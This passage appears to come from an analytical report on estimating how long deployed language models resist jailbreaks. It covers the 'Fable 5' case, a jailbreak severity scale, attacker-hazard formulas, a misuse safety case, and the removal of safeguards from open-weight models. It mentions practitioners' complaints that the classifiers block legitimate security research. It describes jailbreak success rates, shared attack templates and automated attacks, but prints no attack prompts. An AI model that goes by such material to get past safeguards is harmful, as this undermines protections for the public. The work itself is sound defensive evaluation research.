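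Anthropic also predicted that the classifiers would hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a kind of forecast that developers rarely publish. If that means 40 hours of expert work on average, and each expert's hourly chance of success is constant, ten equally good experts working separately would need only four hours on average before one succeeded. The forecast would be easier to check if Anthropic had said how many experts it assumed and how many hours a day counted as "continuous" attack.

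### Seven possible first successes

The time to first success for Fable 5 could be a few hours or still unknown, depending on what counts:

| What counts as success | First known case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer that the model should refuse | 0DIN's known jailbreaks | Hours after release |
| The same, in a public demonstration | Pliny's claim, which Anthropic disputes | About two days after release |
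| Cyber help that the classifiers should block | Amazon's report | Three days or less after release |
| One complete offensive cyber task | Two cases in the public bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 500 attacker hours per success |
| A universal jailbreak | None found by 30 June | More than three days of public access |
| Dangerous help that weaker models can't give | None by 30 June, according to Anthropic | More than three days of public access |
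| Real harm | None reported to Anthropic by 12 June | More than three days, if anyone would have noticed |

The last three are censored observations.

The bounty's results for single-task jailbreaks had given some warning of what happened in June, though its result for universal jailbreaks had not. Attackers found two single-task jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, so at 500 attacker hours a day they would be expected to find about one a day. With only two cases, the 95% interval runs from about one every eight days to more than three a day. Both cases involved simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, much like the work in Amazon's report.

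Anthropic's announcements use "universal jailbreak" in more than one sense. The launch post defines it as a method that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards were not there. The system card's definition includes methods that unblock "most or all" cyber tasks. A jailbreak that works on 70% of cyber tasks is universal by the system card's definition but probably not by the launch post's.

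Comparing the answers with those of weaker models changes the result again. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability specific to Fable 5. This is a good reason to think the jailbreak did little to help attackers. But the classifiers failed to stop a request they were supposed to stop, and such a flaw may matter more when the next request is more dangerous.

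People ultimately care most about real harm, but it is the hardest of these outcomes to put a date on. An attacker who breaks into a company with Fable 5's help has no reason to mention the model. Anthropic keeps usage records for 30 days, which helps it investigate, but it would first have to recognise the activity as an attack.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic said the events of June had shown that the industry needs a consistent way to assess jailbreaks, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

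The rating combines four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. She can raise this level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but she cannot lower it.

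The scale would make claims about time more precise. "No CJS-3 jailbreak in 30 days" is easier to interpret than "not jailbroken in 30 days". However, a jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

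A rival's release can therefore lengthen Fable 5's time to first serious jailbreak by making the same help available elsewhere. Publicity shortens it, because a method that anyone can look up gets the full score for discoverability. If a tester finds a jailbreak in week one and someone leaks it in week five, the model may reach CJS-3 in week five without any new discovery. Anyone using the scale to time a first success would have to specify the date on which each jailbreak is rated.

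Adding the scores can also give odd results. If each score is out of 4, a public, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers very little help could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret one that gives experts a great deal of help with one kind of attack might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. An assessor can raise the second rating, but the result then depends more on her judgement than on the sum.

It also matters who does the rating. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, even though the government thought it serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic wants to block exploit development, and it's debatable whether the demonstration code counts as that or as ordinary defensive work. A developer has an interest in the milder answer, so an outside assessor with access to the same evidence would be more convincing.

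The scale does not account for the harm of blocking too much. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes complaints from many security practitioners that Fable 5's classifiers get in the way of legitimate research and defence. A developer can improve its record on the scale by refusing more of that work. Nobody yet knows whether a high CJS rating predicts real attacks, and CVSS ratings for software flaws turned out to be a poor guide to which flaws criminals used.

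0DIN had already published its own scoring system. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* says the system covers severity, flexibility and real-world impact. The first serious jailbreak of the same model could fall on different dates under two scales with different criteria.

By September, Anthropic had begun to describe its results by severity, and it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. This can't be compared directly with the earlier statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak might rate below critical and a narrow one might rate as critical.

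### Publicity and a trial cut short

Fable 5 was an unusually attractive target. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after treating such a model as too disruptive for general access. Anthropic described the safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied, which some jailbreakers take as a challenge. Many subscribers could also try to break the model at no extra cost in its first days.

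All of this probably drew far more attempts than a less famous model would get, but nobody has published the number. If attackers spent 500 hours a day, the first three days added 1,500 hours to the bounty's 1,000. At 5,000 hours a day, they added 15,000. The absence of a reported universal jailbreak is much stronger evidence of security in the second case, but only if someone who found one would have reported it.

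The withdrawal ended public testing after about three days. On 30 June, three weeks after the release, Anthropic stated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the public had no access to the model for most of those three weeks. Professional testers continued testing during this period.

The withdrawal also complicates the statistics. Public access to Fable 5 ended because someone had reported a jailbreak, so when the trial ended depended on the attackers' progress, as it did when stuck players quit the password game. If the authorities withdrew every model as soon as attackers made visible progress, few models would suffer a universal jailbreak in public, and a standard survival curve would make them all look safer than they were.

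Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so its safeguards differed from those in use in June. Attackers already had three days' experience with the earlier version. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. This should bring in more reports, so a rise after 1 July would not in itself show that the new safeguards were weaker.

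### 130, 91 and 11

0DIN runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against every new model. Hall reports how many worked on three successive Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. He credits Anthropic with real progress but calls the 11 a minimum, because the suspension cut the test short.

The drop is large enough to suggest that Fable 5 resists known attacks better than its predecessors. Other tests also suggested this. In one, Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

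The size of the improvement is harder to judge from 0DIN's counts. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say whether it was the same for all three models. He writes that 0DIN ran its test before the suspension, but also that the suspension shortened the test. If 0DIN had tried only a quarter of the catalogue by then, the full catalogue might have produced around 44 working attacks instead of eleven. He doesn't explain what counted as a working attack, or how 0DIN treated answers that came from Opus 4.8 after the classifiers had flagged a request. One of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with harmful cyber requests and none worked, so 0DIN's eleven may have involved other subjects.

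0DIN also has a commercial interest. It pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner, which Hall's article recommends, so it benefits when readers believe that every new model needs testing against a large catalogue. The article also attributes the suspension to Pliny's jailbreak, but Anthropic says the suspension followed Amazon's report, and Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* gives the same explanation as Anthropic.

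Even if the counts are right, they imply only a short delay for an attacker who has the catalogue. If the attacker tries N attacks in random order and k of them work, the first success takes (N + 1)/(k + 1) attempts on average. If the catalogue contained 500 attacks, that would be about 4 attempts for Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.8 and 42 for Fable 5, and a program could make 42 attempts in minutes.

### "Jailbroken within days"

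In a two-sentence blog post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that people had bypassed the model's restrictions within days. He didn't mention that Anthropic disputed the claim. One reader commented that the vast majority of users could not do the same, because Pliny seemed to have needed a collection of methods and long experience.

A time counted from release leaves out attackers' earlier work, just as the ten minutes AISI's expert took to apply a public attack leave out the work of developing it. It also leaves out how many people were trying. "Jailbroken in 48 hours" could describe one person working for ten hours or 10,000 people working for ten hours each. The first jailbreak took 10 attacker hours, and the second took up to 100,000. To tell a weak model from one that many people attacked, a reader would need to know how much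 attacking was done, what the jailbreak produced, whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 produced it, and whether anyone else could repeat it.

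## What an estimate for a deployed language model needs and lacks

Anthropic predicted that Fable 5's classifiers would hold for several days of continuous expert attack, but it did not state how many experts it assumed. To predict when a released model will first be successfully attacked, a developer has to estimate how many people will attack it, how often they will try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Beginners and experts differ so much on all three that it makes sense to estimate them separately for each group.

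### The hazard from several classes of attacker

Suppose we sort attackers into classes and number the classes k = 1, 2 and so on. Let Nₖ(t) be the number of attackers in class k on day t, aₖ the number of attempts each of them makes per day, and pₖ(t) the probability that one attempt succeeds. The hazard is the total over all classes:

h(t) = Σ Nₖ(t) · aₖ · pₖ(t)

The probability that no attack has succeeded by day t is

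S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The integral adds up the hazard from release to day t. If the hazard is constant, the expected time to first success is 1/h. For a single class, this is the earlier formula 1/(rp).

Here is an invented example:

| Attackers | Number | Attempts each per day | Chance per attempt | Expected successes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 2,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
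| Skilled attackers | 20 | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |

The hazard is 0.11 per day, so the expected time to first success is 1/0.11, or about 9 days. The skilled attackers make 9% of the attempts but account for 91% of the hazard. Doubling the number of hobbyists reduces the expected time to 8.3 days, while doubling the number of skilled attackers reduces it to 4.8 days.

Suppose the model gets into the news, and ten times as many people of both kinds attack it. The hazard rises to 1.1 per day and the expected time falls to about 22 hours, although the model has not changed. Even if the extra attackers lose interest after three days, there is a 96% chance that somebody has succeeded by then, since S(3) = e^(−3.3) ≈ 0.04.

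### Where the inputs could come from

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, classify attackers by their access and knowledge. Their seven types include a user who can only send prompts and read the replies, a user who sends many queries and learns from the results, an outsider who controls a web page or email that the model will read, and an insider. What counts as an attempt depends on the type of attacker. A user's attempt is a message or a conversation, while an outsider's might be one web page that a thousand people's assistants read. The types also overlap, since an ordinary user may later plant instructions on a public page.

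After release, a developer can estimate Nₖ and aₖ from its account records, for example by counting the accounts whose requests its classifiers flag. But some flagged accounts belong to people who asked an innocent question, and one attacker may use several accounts. Before release, the best guide is probably the previous model's record, adjusted for how much publicity the new model will get.

A model's abilities are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give four reasons why criminals might adopt an AI tool: it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill, or helps them avoid detection. AI-written phishing emails seem to offer most of these advantages. Yet the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after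 ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Scammers may not have been limited by the work of writing emails. But the figures are old, and criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools.

Attack rates also depend on what a model does. A fraud detector that handles strangers' transactions is a more likely target than a model that a company uses only internally, as Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They calculate how much accuracy a company should give up to make a classifier resistant to attack. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, the resistant model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and all errors are equally harmful. If the ordinary model has accuracy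 A on normal inputs and a share q of all inputs are attacks, the resistant model is worth using only if its accuracy is less than A · q below A. For a 95% accurate model, this limit is 0.95 percentage points if 1% of inputs are attacks, and about 0.01 points if one in 10,000 is. A company that doesn't know its attack rate can't tell which limit applies.

Developers could also ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method, which starts from the risk without AI and estimates how AI changes each factor.

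Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate those changes for ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of this difference is to be expected because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Only some of the experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wide uncertainty ranges. When the researchers had a language model play the experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The researchers advise against using their exact results to make decisions.

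The nine models also assume that attackers already have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, because they have jailbroken it or because they run a modified open-weight model. The nine models therefore estimate the harm after a successful jailbreak, but not how long the jailbreak takes.

The chance per attempt is easier to measure, since developers can run expert tests and bounties before release. But its value depends heavily on what counts as success. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses to each unchanged request, their check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100% and their language-model judge gave 50%. If all requests were equally difficult, 50% would mean that each response had about a 0.7% chance of success, while 100% would fit almost any chance above a few per cent.

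A developer could estimate very small probabilities with the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, who note that using queries from a trial release would bring the test closer to real use.

Errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose a developer knows each of the three inputs for the skilled attackers to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. The combined error is then a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, so a best estimate of 10 days for these attackers alone has a plausible range of 1.5 to 67 days.

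### Reporting results per unit of exposure

Measuring the time to a first successful attack in days makes a rarely attacked model look strong, so a developer should also report successes per attempt, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their four systems.

In the example above, there is one success per 100,000 attempts on average, both before and after the tenfold publicity. But publicity can also change who attacks:

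| Situation | Attempts per day | Expected time to first success | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publicity | 11,000 | 9 days | 100,000 |
| Ten times as many of both classes | 110,000 | 22 hours | 100,000 |
| Ten times as many hobbyists only | 101,000 | 5 days | 505,000 |
| Ten times as many skilled attackers only | 20,000 | 24 hours | 19,800 |

The model is identical in all four rows, but a story in a popular newspaper might attract mostly hobbyists and make it look five times stronger per attempt, even though the first success comes sooner. A large prize might attract mostly skilled attackers and make it look five times weaker.

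Reporting a separate rate for each class solves this, since the rates of one in a million and one in 10,000 hold in every row. But the classes are hard to tell apart, because accounts aren't labelled with their owners' skill. In a bounty, organisers can ask participants about their experience or use their past results. After release, a developer might use the number of different methods an account tries, but this would misclassify a beginner using a borrowed program.

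### A Drake equation for attacks

An early attempt to combine such factors came from Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*. The original Drake equation estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals, by multiplying the rate at which stars form by the fraction that have planets and so on. Kalin and colleagues estimate N, the number of successful attacks on a model, as

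N = R · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L.

| Factor | What it represents | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Size of the organisation behind the model | Number of authors |
| f_p | How public the model is | 0 if unpublished, 0.5 if published, 1 if also open source |
| n_e | Complexity | 0 to 1, by number of parameters |
| f_l | How well the model has learned | 0 to 1, relative to the best performance |
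| f_i | Quality control of the inputs | 0 to 1, by size and diversity of the training data |
| f_c | Queries that return usable answers | 0 to 1, by estimated query rate |
| L | Time attackers can query without consequences | Years since release |

For GPT-3, the result is 31 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 5.8. For Google's T5, it is 14.4, the highest of the six public models scored.

These scores are easy to look up or guess, but they have little to do with attacks. If GPT-3's paper had listed 62 authors, the estimate would have doubled. Better training data also raises the predicted number of attacks, although the researchers discuss quality checks as a defence. None of the factors measures how many attackers there are, how often they try or how likely they are to succeed, and the researchers did not compare the results with real attacks. They calculated how closely each factor correlated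 with N, but they had computed N from the same factors, so the correlations don't test the equation.

Kalin and colleagues presented the equation more as a way to think about the relevant factors than as a new risk model. They asked how to quantify each factor, what to do if the factors are correlated, and how the factors change when builders and attackers respond to each other. They also drew attention to popularity, which many technical papers leave out. An attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used design can exploit it in many places.

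### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from measured effort instead. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer that wants to keep the expected harm from its AI assistant below a threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

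1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker.
4. It combines the testers' curves and extends them to longer periods.
5. It uses a model of novices' behaviour to convert the hours into expected yearly harm, and subtracts the harm they would cause without the assistant.
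6. After release, testing continues. If the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

In step 3, the developer tells a tester when the system would have banned her, but lets her continue and adds a penalty to her time. The penalty is the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a separate team measures. Suppose a tester needs 30 hours for 20 requests and would have lost four accounts. If each new account takes 5 hours, her total is 50 hours.

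For step 5, let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day if there are no safeguards, and E(r) the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. Safeguards do not change what the novice can achieve with r answers, only how long it takes to get them:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q),

where p(t) is the chance that a project succeeds after time t. The expected yearly harm is

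M · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where M is the number of projects per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work. (The published formula for the harm without an assistant contains the success probability for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

For example, suppose ten novices start a project each year, and each needs 60 answers to have a 10% chance of success. At two requests a day, getting the answers takes 30 days without safeguards, or 75 days if the safeguards add 45. If half the novices would keep working for 30 days but only one in ten would for 75, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 0.1 a year.

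One tester's time to first success is E(1), the first point on her curve. The rest of the curve shows whether a jailbreak works only once or for all 60 requests, which matters more for a long project.

The weakest inputs to Clymer and colleagues' estimate are the ones that no test of the language model can supply. Experts have to guess how many novices will start a project, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. In the example, the expected harm doubles if one novice in five, rather than one in ten, would work for 75 days, and there may be no past cases to show which figure is right. The researchers call the example a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution leads to false alarms.

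The repair period also relies on the questionable assumption that a jailbreak's release doesn't change how many people start projects or when. The researchers simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available. With their example values, the risk crossed the threshold three months later, so a one-month response was fast enough. If the news attracted many more novices, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

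The method also works badly for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because a developer could not respond in time. But for slow projects, it combines testers' hours, account bans and repair times in one calculation, and a critic can dispute each number separately. The Drake equation's inputs are easier to obtain, but changing them wouldn't show a developer which safeguard to improve.

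### Easy topics, shared attacks and frequent updates

Even with good estimates of every input, the time to first success can be misleading for a language model, because its safeguards do not protect all topics equally. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a challenge in which some participants succeeded by simply asking for what they wanted. Suppose 1% of the 11,000 daily attempts in the example concern a poorly defended topic where half of them work. There would then be 55 successes a day, and the first would come after about 26 minutes on average, even if the first success on the dangerous topics would take 9 days. The remedy is to estimate the time separately for each topic and level of severity, as the seven possible first successes for Fable 5 suggest.

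Attackers also share what they find. If a skilled attacker publishes a jailbreak that works one time in ten, the 2,000 hobbyists go from one success every hundred days to 1,000 successes a day. Reuse can take little effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from bounties, British and American government testers, and academic papers. Each was a template that an attacker could apply to a new request without using another language model.

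Attackers can reach a first success sooner by sharing partial results and reusing attacks developed against older models, though sharing after that success can't change when it happened. A developer can reduce this effect by trying every known attack before release. It should then report both how long it took someone to discover a new jailbreak and how long it takes another person to use it once it is public.

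The model also changes. Developers may update their classifiers every week, so an attack that succeeds in the fifth week may have beaten safeguards that did not exist at the start. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes gaps in the evidence on safeguards partly to the pace of these changes, which makes it hard to run realistic tests and collect systematic data.

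One remedy is to treat each version as a separate trial that ends without a success if an update comes first. Suppose a developer replaces the safeguards every seven days. Out of ten versions, four fail after 2, 3, 5 and 6 days, and six last the full week. The total is 58 days with four successful attacks, or 14.5 days per success. This assumes that the versions are about equally strong and that the developer updates on a fixed schedule. If the developer updates whenever attackers seem close to success, the estimate will be too high, for the same reason that Fable 5's withdrawal distorted its record.

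### Hidden successes and automated attempts

Many successful attackers have reasons to keep quiet. If each success in the example has a 10% chance of becoming public, the first public success comes after 91 days on average, compared with 9 days for the first success of any kind. A developer who relies on public reports would overestimate the expected time by a factor of ten.

Clymer and colleagues propose that testers look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets. A developer can also search its stored conversations for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched old download records for malicious files. This search can show that the first success happened earlier than previously known, but only within the period the stored conversations cover.

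Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The same method can give a rough count of hidden jailbreaks. Suppose a developer finds 30 working jailbreaks through monitoring and bounty hunters independently find 20, with 6 on both lists. The bounty hunters found 6 of the developer's 30, or a fifth, so their 20 are probably about a fifth of the total, which gives 100. But jailbreaks that are easy to find tend to appear on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

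Automation makes the number of attempts a poor measure of effort. A program that makes 100,000 attempts a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, adds as much to the hazard as the 20 skilled attackers. In the challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* describes, automated attacks had the highest success rate of any category, so a program's attempts aren't necessarily less likely to succeed than a person's.

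Programs should therefore have their own class, and their effort is easier to compare in money. At two cents per attempt, one success would cost the program's owner $20,000 on average. If the developer limits each account to 100 attempts a day, the owner also needs 1,000 accounts to maintain the same pace, which raises the cost and makes the activity easier to notice. These figures assume independent attempts.

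### Open weights

With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the safeguards instead of looking for a jailbreak. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed that were published on the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, often in formats that run on home computers. People published about 89 such originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after the release of a tool that reduced the work to a single command.

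An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Its count is probably more comparable to 10a Labs' total of 12,360 repositories, which includes repackaged copies, than to the 3,471 originals. The average is a poor guide to a typical model, since the tenth most downloaded alone had about 2.6 million downloads. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, and many people who want an uncensored model have no harmful purpose. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious.

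According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can remove models, which significantly hinders casual users. But 10a Labs notes that removing one copy leaves the others available on separate accounts and sites.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing the worst harm an open-weight model could do after malicious retraining, which amounts to treating the time to first success as zero. Developers who try to make safeguards harder to remove could still report how much expert time and computing removal takes. That would be a time to first success for tampering, though after one person succeeds, everyone else can download the result.

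### From the first success to harm

A jailbreak may get an answer too poor to use. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attack removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed roughly 85%. The researchers warned that attackers could probably develop jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

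*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. Most of its jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies relied mainly on academic attacks. The jailbreak that OpenAI tested on GPT-5.6 Sol also barely reduced the model's performance. A developer should therefore measure the quality of the answers each time rather than assume that jailbreaking has weakened the model.

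Even a good answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, and the first person to succeed is often a researcher who reports the method. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, months passed between the jailbreak and the point where risk became unacceptable. A model that lasts 30 days before the first successful attack may do more harm than one that lasts 5, depending on what its developer does after the attack.

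### Measures to report alongside the time

If testing continues after the first success, a success rate per unit of exposure is much more precise than a single time to first success. With one success in 100,000 attempts, the 95% interval for the average number of attempts needed runs from about 18,000 to 4 million. With ten successes in a million attempts, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 54,000 and 209,000. A contest can keep the same safeguards until it has ten successes, but the safeguards on a deployed model usually can't stay the same that long, because the developer should repair each weakness as soon as it learns of it.

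The cost per success shows which attackers would find a jailbreak worth the effort. In the example, the skilled attackers need 10,000 attempts on average, or 200 days of work. At $400 a day, each success costs $80,000, with or without publicity. A criminal who expects to gain $5,000 wouldn't pay that, but one who expects to gain $1 million might. The figure includes only the cost of finding a jailbreak, so an attacker's cost falls sharply once somebody publishes a working method.

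The time to detect and repair a jailbreak determines how long other people can use it. If the jailbreak succeeds 1,000 times a day, a developer that takes three days allows 3,000 harmful answers, and one that takes 12 hours allows 500.

Reliability engineers combine the time to failure with the time to repair. Suppose one model lasts 30 days on average before somebody breaks it, and its developer takes 10 days to notice and repair the weakness. Another lasts 5 days, but its developer needs 4 hours. If these cycles repeat, the first model is open to a working jailbreak 25% of the time and the second 3% of the time, although the first lasts six times as long. The comparison holds only if both developers measure repair time from the first use of each jailbreak. A developer that starts counting when it receives a report will record a fast repair even if attackers have been using the jailbreak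 for months.
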